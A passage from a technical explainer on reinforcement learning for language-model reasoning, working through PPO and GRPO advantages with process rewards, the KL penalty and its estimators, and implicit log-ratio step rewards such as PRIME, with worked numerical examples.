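Training makes the first two steps more probable and the third less probable, even though all three belong to the same wrong solution. The direction of each change depends on whether the return is above or below the value model's prediction, not on whether the return is positive. If the value model had predicted −1.6 at the start of the β = 0.2 case, even the return of −1.4 would have given a positive advantage.

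A return includes everything that happens later in the solution, much of which has little to do with the current step. This makes it a noisy measure. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed the estimator that PPO normally uses to reduce the noise. It starts from the one-step surprise,

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V(cₜ₊₁) − V(cₜ),

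where rₜ is the reward for token t, V is the value model's prediction, and γ is a discount on later rewards. It is positive when the reward and the new prediction together exceed the old prediction. The advantage is a weighted sum of this surprise and all later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ) · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the later surprises count. The table shows its effect on the example, with γ = 1 and each step treated as a single action.

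| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.30 |
| λ = 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.30 |
| λ = 0 | 0.20 | 0.42 | −0.30 |

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the return minus the value, as before. Step 2 gets only 0.12 because the poor step after it lowers its return. With λ = 0, the value model's prediction replaces the rewards from later steps, so step 2 gets 0.72 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.42.

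If γ is 1, then λ = 1 gives the right update on average even when the value model is inaccurate, but it needs many samples. Lower values of λ make the update less noisy, but they let the value model's errors bias it. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more serious than noise, because more data doesn't remove it and training may settle on a poor policy.

In practice the sum runs over tokens, so λ = 0.95 discounts later rewards much more heavily than it appears to in the table. Both Pan and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues use this value, with γ = 1. A reward 50 tokens later then has a direct weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and one 150 tokens later has about 0.05%. A final-answer reward at the end of a long solution affects the early tokens almost entirely through the value model's predictions. Giving a reward at the end of each step puts some reward much closer to the tokens responsible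 for it.

Step scores would matter less with a perfect value model. In the pens problem, writing 4 × 12 = 46 lowered the policy's chance of success by 0.50. With only a final-answer reward and no KL charge, an accurate value model would make the one-step surprise exactly −0.50, so the update would penalize the wrong line without any PRM. Step scores can help when the value model hasn't yet learned that the line lowers the chance of success. If they measure correctness instead of progress, they also change what the policy is trained to do.

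### What the value model must predict

Without step rewards or a KL penalty, the value model has to predict the chance of a correct answer, a number between 0 and 1. With both, it has to predict the weighted sum of all remaining step scores, plus the reward for the answer, minus all remaining KL charges. That total depends on how many more steps the policy will write. If every step scores 0.9, the correct prediction drops by about 0.9 each time the policy completes a step, even when the solution is going well.

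The trainer fits the value model's predictions by minimizing their squared difference from the observed returns. Ivison and colleagues start the value model from the parameters of their reward model, while some other implementations use the supervised model or the original pretrained one. Pan and colleagues start from a model trained as an ORM, to avoid the added complexity of a PRM. This suits their method, which gives a single score at the end, but it would be a poor starting point for predicting a sum of step scores. On a problem with a 70% chance of success and three steps likely to score 0.9 each, an ORM predicts 0.7, but the expected return before KL penalties is 2.7 + 0.7 = 3.4 if the step scores and the final score have equal weights.

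Bad value predictions can destabilize training. When Ivison and colleagues tried to save time by sampling 512 responses at once and then updating on 64 at a time, training became severely unstable. They found that the value model wasn't learning fast enough to supply reliable advantages, and fixed this by recomputing the predictions and token probabilities with the current models before each 64-response update. Their value model only had to predict one score per response and the KL penalties. Step rewards probably make the value model harder to train, though their experiments didn't test that.

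Many implementations also rescale the advantages within each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as Ivison and colleagues do. This keeps the size of the updates stable when the scale of the rewards changes, but it doesn't correct an imbalance between step scores and answer rewards.

### The clipped update

The step scores have now done their work, and the last part of the iteration is ordinary PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the ratio

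ρₜ = π_θ(aₜ | cₜ) / π_old(aₜ | cₜ),

where π_old is the policy that wrote the solutions in this batch. The update then increases the average over all tokens of

min( ρₜ · Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ).

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearest limit. A common value for ε is 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2.

For a token in step 1 of the example, with an advantage of 0.32, the expression grows as the token becomes more probable, until the ratio reaches 1.2. At a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term is 0.416 and the clipped term is 0.384. The expression takes the smaller value, 0.384, and raising the token's probability further doesn't increase it. For a token in step 3, with an advantage of −0.30, the expression grows as the token becomes less probable, until the ratio falls to 0.8.

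Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If updates on other tokens have raised the ratio of that step 3 token to 1.3, the unclipped term is −0.39 and the clipped term is −0.36. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

The 2017 tests used seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, the best of several KL penalties scored 0.74, and training with neither scored −0.39. Those KL penalties measured the distance from π_old, while the one in the reward above penalizes drift from the reference model. Clipping applies to one batch at a time, so this drift can grow over thousands of updates that each stay within the clipping range.

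π_ref and π_old are easy to confuse, because the formulas in the appendix of Ivison and colleagues have π_ref where Schulman and colleagues have π_old. The two models are identical only at the start of training. How often clipping has an effect also depends on the number of updates per batch. Ivison and colleagues make one update per batch by default, so the ratio is still 1 when they compute the gradient. Gao and colleagues split each batch into four parts and update on them in turn, so the policy has already changed by the second part.

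A step score still doesn't identify which token in the step was wrong. In Solution C of the pens problem, the last step reads 30 ÷ 5 = 5, and only the final digit is wrong. A low score at the end of that step lowers the return of every token in it. Only the value model can distinguish the correct tokens from the wrong one, by predicting a low return only after the wrong digit.

### Paying once at the last token

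Pan and colleagues used a PRM in a different way. They combined its scores into one number and paid that at the last token of the solution, leaving only the KL charge for the other tokens. For the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their four ways of combining give

- an average of 0.67,
- a product of 0.216,
- a maximum of 0.9,
- a minimum of 0.3.

The maximum is used because one decisively good step may be enough to solve the problem. The minimum scores a solution by its worst step. Final accuracy in the experiments depended strongly on this choice.

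With a single reward for the whole solution, every step shares the same score. Using the minimum and β = 0.04, the returns in the example are −0.38, −0.18 and −0.10, compared with 1.32, 0.62 and −0.10 when each step gets its own score. The returns now differ between steps only because of the KL penalties. The policy therefore gets no direct information about where the solution went wrong, and providing that information was the main argument for step feedback. However, none of the four ways of computing the shared score can give more than 1, however many steps the policy writes.

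Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of reward timing in an experiment on a different task. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using scores between 0 and 1 from an existing toxicity detector. One version gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. The sum of these sentence rewards differs from the single reward only by a constant, so both versions rank finished texts in the same way.

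The average worst-case toxicity among four samples fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with a single reward and 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. Rewarding each sentence also made the texts more fluent by the researchers' measure. These results are averages over three training runs. However, the texts had at most 48 tokens, and toxicity is much easier to locate in a sentence than a reasoning error, so the size of the gain may not carry over to mathematics.

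### GRPO with step rewards

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but has no value model. With step rewards, the policy writes a group of solutions to one problem, and the PRM scores every step in all of them. The trainer normalizes each score by subtracting the mean of all the scores and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of all steps that end at or after that token.

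Suppose a group contains only two solutions, X and Y. X is the solution from the PPO example, and Y is the same except that its third step is good. The six step scores have a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.21.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| X, normalized score | 0.62 | 0.16 | −2.19 |
| X, advantage | −1.41 | −2.03 | −2.19 |
| Y, PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
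| Y, normalized score | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Y, advantage | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The first step scores 0.9 in both solutions, but its advantage is −1.41 in X and 1.41 in Y because of the steps that follow. If the two first steps are identical, the updates roughly cancel out. If they differ in wording, training reinforces the wording in Y without good reason, and only more samples can average this out. PPO with λ = 1 also lowers the advantage of earlier steps when later ones score poorly, but a lower λ can limit this because PPO has a value prediction for each position.

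The method also has a small systematic error, because each solution counts toward the average it is compared with. *SocialRL* (2026), which uses a discounted version of the same sum for conversations, proves that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/G, where G is the number of solutions in the group. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update, but it doesn't change the direction when the group is large.

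In GRPO, the trainer usually adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of including it in the rewards, so the returns in the example would be 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3 for any β. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) does this for both GRPO and PPO when training models that solve tasks over many interactions. It also adds the outcome reward at the last step and normalizes returns only among attempts that reach the same step. If all attempts fail, the outcome reward is the same for each of them and cancels, so the policy learns from the differences in their step scores, whereas it would learn nothing from the group with only an outcome reward.

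Other recent methods normalize the two kinds of reward separately, which makes their relative weight easier to control. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), on models that operate graphical interfaces, keeps the usual outcome advantage and adds a weighted process advantage, normalized over all steps in the group. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also keeps the outcome advantage and adds a signal passed back from later steps to discourage unnecessary reasoning. *PAPO* (2026) gives each solution one score for its reasoning and compares these scores only among solutions with correct answers. A wrong solution therefore gets no credit for its steps, whether they are correct or only look correct.

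Normalization can give step rewards far more influence than intended. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents trained with GRPO in groups of four attempts of about 50 steps each. Its step rewards are differences between successive scores, so they nearly cancel over an attempt and can change the total return only slightly. But the software normalized all of the roughly 200 step rewards together. The largest possible normalized value among n numbers is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four attempts but about 14 for 200 steps. The measured advantages, both positive and negative, reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, which would have been impossible if the software had normalized the four total returns.

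Gao and colleagues also tried normalized step scores, in their case with PPO, and training became unstable after the first few passes over the data.

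## What does the KL penalty do?

The KL penalty is older than PPO. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used it to train small networks that write melodies and propose drug-like molecules. A network trained only to predict the next note wrote melodies that wandered and repeated themselves, so the researchers added rewards for following rules of music theory. Because such rules can't fully describe a good melody, the researchers also penalized the network's KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original. They wanted the penalty to preserve what the network had learned from real music and to keep its output varied.

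The KL divergence is the average of ln π − ln π_ref, so subtracting it from the reward favors text to which the frozen model assigns high probability, and also favors variety by spreading probability over many continuations. Jaques and colleagues compared this with adding only ln π_ref to the reward. Without the −ln π term, the optimal policy always picks the same musical note in a given situation.

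Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty when training GPT-2 with PPO. They trained a reward model on people's choices among four continuations of a text, then subtracted β · ln(π / π_ref) from its score. They too wanted varied output, and they gave two further reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, so the policy shouldn't move too far from such text. Second, on some tasks people judged only the style, such as whether a continuation was happy, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

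Runs with the same β sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. So for some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per adjustment if the divergence was too high and lowering it if the divergence was too low.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies the KL penalty at every token to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. The reference model is the supervised fine-tuned model.

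That reason is weaker when a program checks the final answer, because the check doesn't become less accurate as the writing changes. It applies again when a PRM scores the steps, since a PRM is also a learned reward model. In both cases, the penalty is still useful for keeping output varied and preserving general ability.

### Total drift and single updates

PPO's clipping applies to one update at a time, so it doesn't limit the policy's total drift from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.05, and each batch of training raises the policy's probability for that token by 20%, the usual clipping limit. The probability passes 0.5 after 13 batches. No batch has exceeded the clipping range, but the policy is now about 0.94 nats from the reference model at that position, and the KL penalty applies to that whole distance.

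However, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite drift, so the penalty doesn't set a hard limit. A formula gives how much drift a given reward can offset.

### The best policy under the penalty

For one problem, let y stand for a possible solution and R(y) for its total reward. The policy should maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sums run over all possible solutions. The solution to this problem is

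π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) / Z.

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp( R(y) / β ) over all solutions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the maximum, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

R(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z.

Some step rewards are based on this equation. Here it serves to replace R(y) in the objective, which then simplifies to

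J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result this way, though Ziegler and colleagues used the formula in 2019.

Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the correct answer with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. At β = 0.5, the correct answer gets a weight of 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 and the wrong one keeps its weight of 0.9. The probability of the correct answer is then 0.74 / 1.64 ≈ 0.45.

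| β | Probability of the correct answer | KL divergence (nats) | Charge, β × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | 0.23 |

The divergence can't go much higher than in the last row. A policy that always gives the same answer has a divergence of ln(1/π_ref) nats, which is ln 10 ≈ 2.303 here, so any smaller β gives nearly the same policy. The limit is much higher for a rarer answer. If the reference model gives the correct answer once in a million attempts, the best policy gives it only about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 but 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05.

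The formula also implies that the ratio between the probabilities of solutions with equal rewards doesn't change, because the factor exp(R/β) is the same for each. In the pens problem, solutions A and B both reach the correct answer, but B does so through two errors that cancel. If the reference model writes A three times as often as B, so does the best policy under an outcome reward, at any β. Training moves probability from wrong solutions such as C to A and B in the same 3-to-1 ratio. In theory, then, an outcome reward with a KL penalty doesn't reduce the share of bad reasoning among correct solutions to a problem. Step rewards can reduce that share. If each solution also earns its average step score, A gets 2 and B gets 1.33, and at β = 0.5 the ratio rises from 3 to about 11.

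All this assumes a fixed reference model. Some trainers periodically replace it with the current policy, which can let the drift continue. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training, each starting from a new reference model, have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k. In the example, five rounds at β = 0.5 would raise the correct answer to 0.9996, the same as one round at β = 0.1. In the paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference gave a significantly higher true reward than lowering β, which the paper attributes to how the optimization proceeds.

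### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes's rule. The reference model is the prior (the beliefs held before seeing the evidence), the factor exp(R/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior (the updated beliefs). In the example, the prior odds of the correct answer are 1 to 9. At β = 0.5 the evidence multiplies them by about 7.4, giving odds of 7.4 to 9, or a probability of 0.45. A strong penalty therefore means a modest update, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains. However, the reward isn't literally an observation, and the trainer decides how much it counts as evidence by choosing β.

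Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it doesn't depend on a faulty reward. Even if one text really were the best, nobody would want a language model that writes only that text. Their argument is weaker for mathematics with an outcome reward. Very many solutions earn the highest reward there, so the reward doesn't favor collapse onto one of them, although collapse could still happen.

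They also argue that the combination succeeds because of the penalty rather than the reward maximization. Reinforcement learning degenerates without a penalty, whereas methods that minimize a KL divergence to a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning. This evidence came from tasks such as translation, summarization and dialogue, and the later reasoning models trained without a penalty are hard to reconcile with this argument.

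The researchers acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, as others had found, the reward in training with human feedback grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

Under Bayes's rule, no evidence can raise a prior of zero. If π_ref(y) is 0, then π*(y) is 0 however large the reward, because a policy that gave y any probability would have an infinite KL divergence from π_ref. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the reverse: if the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the best policy. Ordinary language models give every token a probability above zero, so the practical problem is extremely improbable solutions, like the one-in-a-million answer above. Separately, a policy can't earn a reward for a solution it never samples, with or without a penalty.

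### How close training gets to the optimum

Ziegler and colleagues checked PPO against the formula on a task with a known reward. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them by exp(R/β) to estimate the best achievable reward. After two million continuations, PPO was still well short of that estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

The network may also be unable to represent the optimum, π*, exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers this case and makes a qualitative prediction that when β is small, training tends towards policies that produce a few correct solutions very reliably, because the gain from answering correctly more often outweighs closeness to the reference model. π* would instead keep all correct solutions in the proportions they had under the reference model.

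The KL penalty adds little when the policy almost stops using one of the reference model's methods, because of the direction in which the divergence is measured. Suppose the reference model solves a problem in ten equally likely ways, and the policy reduces the probability of one to one in a million and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The penalty measures the divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is only 0.11 nats. The divergence in the other direction is 1.06 nats, because the reference model still uses the lost method a tenth of the time.

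*ARMOR* (2026) measured the KL divergence in both directions during training. Raising β sharply reduced the direction used in the penalty, but the reverse direction fell much more slowly. The paper concludes that the policy was still dropping useful ways of reasoning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward objective itself, and argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning to do so. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), however, finds in a theoretical analysis that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. The penalty is useful mainly when the reference model is already reasonably capable.

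### Estimating the divergence

An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible solution, so trainers estimate it from the tokens that the policy writes. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, discussed the estimators that people now call k1, k2 and k3. With u = π_ref / π for the sampled token, they are

- k1 = −ln u,
- k2 = ½ (ln u)²,
- k3 = u − 1 − ln u.

InstructGPT used k1, and DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used k3, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026). In the earlier example, the reference model gives 48 and 46 a probability of 0.5 each after "4 × 12 =", and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, so the true divergence is 0.37.

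| Sampled token | Share of samples | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 46 | 0.1 | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

k1 and k3 are right on average, but k2 is not. A single k1 value can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this and k3's lower variance as reasons GRPO uses k3. The lower variance depends on the two models being close. If the policy's probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the true divergence would be 0.005, and the standard deviation of single values would be 0.10 for k1 and less than 0.001 for k3. In the table above, the two estimators vary about equally.

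### In the reward or in the loss

Training depends on the penalty's slope, which is how fast the penalty changes as the policy changes. An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong slope. In the example, the true divergence rises at a rate of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 as the probability of 48 increases, so the penalty should push that probability down in proportion to that rate.

The KL divergence is an average over tokens sampled from the policy, so changing the policy changes both the estimator's value for each token and how often each token appears. The gradient of the divergence includes both effects. Putting the estimator in the loss, as in GRPO, captures only the first, because the software differentiates the estimator's values but treats the sampled tokens as fixed. Putting it in the reward, as in classic PPO, captures only the second, because the software treats the values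 as constants.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems. The table shows their results next to the slopes from the example.

| Estimator | Placement | Average slope (correct: 2.20) | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | 2.20 | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
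| k3 | Reward | −2.25 | Collapse |
| k3 | Loss | 4.44 | Stable |
| k2 | Loss | 2.20 | Not tested |

With k1 in the loss, the pushes from different tokens cancel on average, so the penalty only adds noise. With k3 in the reward, the slope in the example has the wrong sign. The policy already gives 46 a lower probability than the reference model does, and the large penalty of 2.39 on that token lowers it further. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the high bias and variance of this combination. The collapse occurred, partly or completely, at every β they tried.

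Of the two stable combinations, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss on test problems for both Qwen and Llama. At β = 0.05, the average relative gain for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The size of the gain depends on the model and the task.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, had found a smaller difference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with a very weak penalty, and k3 in the loss gave about the same training reward for a given KL divergence as a correct gradient. They suggest that the model stayed so close to the reference that the direction of the divergence hardly mattered. It did matter when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the correct gradient steadily lowered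 the divergence and k3 in the loss made little progress. Shah and colleagues also used a different measure, accuracy on test problems rather than training reward.

Tang and Munos prove that k3 in the loss produces the gradient of the swapped divergence, from the reference model to the policy, so the error in the slope of 4.44 is more than one of scale. The optimum also changes. In the example with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct answer would reach 0.59 instead of 0.45 at β = 0.5, and 0.91 instead of 0.9996 at β = 0.1. The same β therefore has a different effect in GRPO than in classic PPO.

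One way to get the right slope for a single token is to use k2 in the loss, as Tang and Munos and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) both show, even though k2's value is wrong. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that training was stable only with k2 on diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. Another way is to use the same estimator in both the reward and the loss. For k3 in the example, the two slopes add up to 4.44 − 2.25 ≈ 2.20.

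*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a related correction, which multiplies k3 in the loss by the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the solutions. The gradient of this ratio supplies the missing part. According to the paper, plain k3 has the largest error on tokens that are far less probable under the policy than under the reference model. The ratio also corrects for tokens sampled from an earlier policy. Without such a correction, k3 doesn't estimate either KL divergence on those tokens, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*.

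A loss made up of separate token terms also ignores how a token affects the penalties on later tokens. Tang and Munos got faster progress in the imitation task when they included those later penalties. Putting k1 in the reward includes them automatically, because a token's return contains all the penalties that follow it.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) also improves the estimate, without changing where the KL penalty is applied. It reduces the variance by computing the divergence at each position over all possible next tokens, instead of only the one the policy wrote.

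### Longer solutions and larger charges

The KL divergence for a whole solution is a sum over its tokens, so every token on which the models differ adds to it. If the average is 0.02 nats per token, a 300-token solution has an expected divergence of 6 nats, and a 10,000-token solution has 200. At β = 0.04, the penalties are 0.24 and 8. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1, the net reward for a correct solution is 0.76 at the shorter length and −7 at the longer one.

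For the same reason, a target for the total divergence doesn't carry over between tasks. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats on one style task and 10 on another, with 24-token continuations. That is 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token. At the same rate, a 1,000-token solution would have a total divergence of 250 to 417 nats.

Length alone doesn't increase the KL penalty, because tokens to which the policy and the reference model give the same probability add nothing to it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that the penalty grows at least in proportion to length, but only by assuming that the policy deviates noticeably from the reference model at a constant share of positions. It uses this result to argue that the penalty discourages a policy from making its answers agree by letting its reasoning degenerate.

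The best policy under an outcome reward doesn't need to deviate that much. The two answers in the earlier example can stand for all wrong solutions and all correct ones. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, a policy can solve it every time with a total divergence of only 2.30 nats, whether the solutions have 100 tokens or 10,000, as long as it writes the correct solutions in the same relative proportions as the reference model. In practice, training updates also raise the probability of incidental wording in successful solutions, and over a long text these small changes add up to a larger divergence.

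Whether the penalty grows with length also depends on the implementation. If the penalty is in the loss and the trainer averages over each solution's tokens instead of summing, a long solution is penalized no more than a short one with the same average drift per token.

The reward for an extra step can easily outweigh the KL penalty on its added length. At a KL of 0.02 nats per token and a β of 0.04, a 50-token step adds a penalty of 0.04, while a PRM might give it a score of 0.9. The penalty is even smaller when the reference model already assigns high probability to the step's phrasing, so the KL penalty does little to prevent padding.

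## Can a log-probability ratio serve as a step reward?

Solving the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty for the reward gives R(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z, where the last term is the same for every solution to a problem. If we had the best policy π*, we could therefore recover a solution's reward, up to a constant, from the probabilities that π* and the reference model give it. The log-ratio is a sum with one term per token, so it assigns a number to every token and every step without step labels. Several methods use these numbers as rewards.

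### Splitting the reward over tokens and steps

If the reward for token t is β · ln( π*(aₜ | cₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | cₜ) ), the rewards over a whole solution sum to R(y) − β · ln Z. But many other per-token rewards would have the same sum, so it isn't obvious that these give each step the credit it deserves.

To check, let h be a solution up to some point. The probability that π* writes h is the sum of its probabilities for all complete solutions that begin with h. Each of these is the reference model's probability times exp(R/β) / Z, so

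π*(h) = π_ref(h) · E[ exp(R/β) | h ] / Z,

where E averages over the ways the reference model might finish h. After taking logarithms, the token rewards up to h add up to

V(h) − V(start), with V(h) = β · ln E[ exp(R/β) | h ].

A step's reward is therefore V after the step minus V before it. This is a kind of progress, like the scores of Setlur and colleagues. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model would finish correctly with chance q, then

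V = β · ln( 1 − q + q · exp(1/β) ).

V is 0 when q is 0 and 1 when q is 1. For values of q in between, V also depends on β. With a large β, V is close to q, which the soft rollout estimate measures. With a very small β, V is close to 1 whenever success is possible, much like the hard estimate.

The table applies this to the pens problem, using the earlier made-up chances of success as the reference model's.

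| Step | Change in q | Step reward, β = 0.5 | Step reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 12 = 48 | 0.70 to 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 4 × 12 = 46 | 0.70 to 0.20 | −0.44 | −0.06 |
| 46 − 18 = 30, written after 4 × 12 = 46 | 0.20 to 0.90 | +0.54 | +0.08 |
| 30 ÷ 5 = 5, written after a correct 30 | 0.90 to 0 | −0.95 | −0.99 |

At β = 0.05, the multiplication error receives only a small negative reward because the reference model can still recover from it. Nearly all the negative reward goes to the step that ends the last chance of success.

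Like other progress rewards, the log-ratio reward is large and positive for the second error in Solution B. Solutions A and B also have the same total, 1 − V(start), because both end in the right answer. So exact log-ratio rewards can't favor sound reasoning over two mistakes that happen to cancel out. On average, they push the policy in the same direction as the outcome reward. They help by giving credit earlier, which makes the updates less noisy.

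### When the sums track success

In practice π* is unavailable, so a trained model, π_φ, replaces it in the numerator. Its log-ratio score for a complete solution is r_φ(y) = β · ln( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ). The derivation still works with r_φ in place of R and no constant, so the token rewards up to h add up to β · ln E[ exp(r_φ/β) | h ]. This is true of any two language models, including badly trained ones.

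The partial sums therefore summarize the scores that π_φ would give to the possible endings. They track the chance of success only if those scores separate correct solutions from wrong ones across the endings the reference model might write. Training checks this on a small sample of complete solutions. A paper listed by OpenTrain objects that training constrains the log-ratio in such models, usually called implicit PRMs, only as a total for the whole solution, but the trainer then uses it token by token or step by step.

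The chance of success is also the reference model's, which may differ considerably from that of a policy late in training.

### Estimating the step value from rollouts

One way to avoid a learned log-ratio is to estimate V directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, do this with rollouts. They write η for 1/β and label each step with

(1/η) · ln E[ exp(η · R) ],

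averaged over completions by the initial model. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts from a step succeed. The soft label is 0.25, the hard label is 1, and the new label at η = 2 is about 0.48. The score is V itself, not the change in V, so it doesn't measure progress.

They also derive a second formula for the same value, using completions by the best policy:

−(1/η) · ln E[ exp(−η · R) ].

If the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and η is 2, the best policy succeeds about 45% of the time, and both formulas give 0.25. The first formula gives extra weight to successful completions, and the second to failed ones. Zhang and colleagues note that a trainer who keeps relabeling with the current policy would have to move gradually from the first formula to the second; relabeling with the fixed initial model avoids this.

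They sampled 15 solutions per problem from GSM8K and MATH and ran 16 rollouts from each step. They then trained PRMs based on Llama-3.1-8B, using about 1.5 million step labels for each of two generators. To improve a policy, they sampled 16 solutions per question, scored each by its worst step, and fine-tuned the policy on the best ones. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Labels for the PRM | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
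|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.9 | 28.6 | 82.0 | 42.8 |
| Soft | 78.7 | 30.1 | 82.8 | 43.2 |
| Hard | 79.0 | 32.0 | 82.7 | 43.6 |
| Entropy-regularized | 79.5 | 32.8 | 83.1 | 44.2 |

The new labels score highest in all four columns, but they lead the next best by only 0.3 to 0.8 points. A single accuracy figure on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test problems has a standard error of about 1 point. The method uses the PRM only to select whole solutions, so these results don't show how the labels would work as step rewards in PPO.

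### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which learns the log-ratio during reinforcement learning. Its reward for each token is

β · ln( π_φ(aₜ | cₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | cₜ) ),

where π_φ is the reward model, itself an ordinary language model. If π_φ gives a token a probability of 0.6, the reference model gives it 0.3, and β is 0.05, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.035. With the two probabilities swapped, it is −0.035.

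The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as copies of the same supervised fine-tuned model. One iteration then goes like this:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks the answers. In mathematics the outcome reward is 1 or 0, and in programming it is the share of test cases passed.
3. The trainer drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
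4. The reward model and the reference model each read the remaining solutions, and their probabilities give the token rewards.
5. The trainer updates the reward model on the same solutions, using only their outcome rewards as labels.
6. The trainer combines token rewards and outcome rewards into advantages, then updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss.

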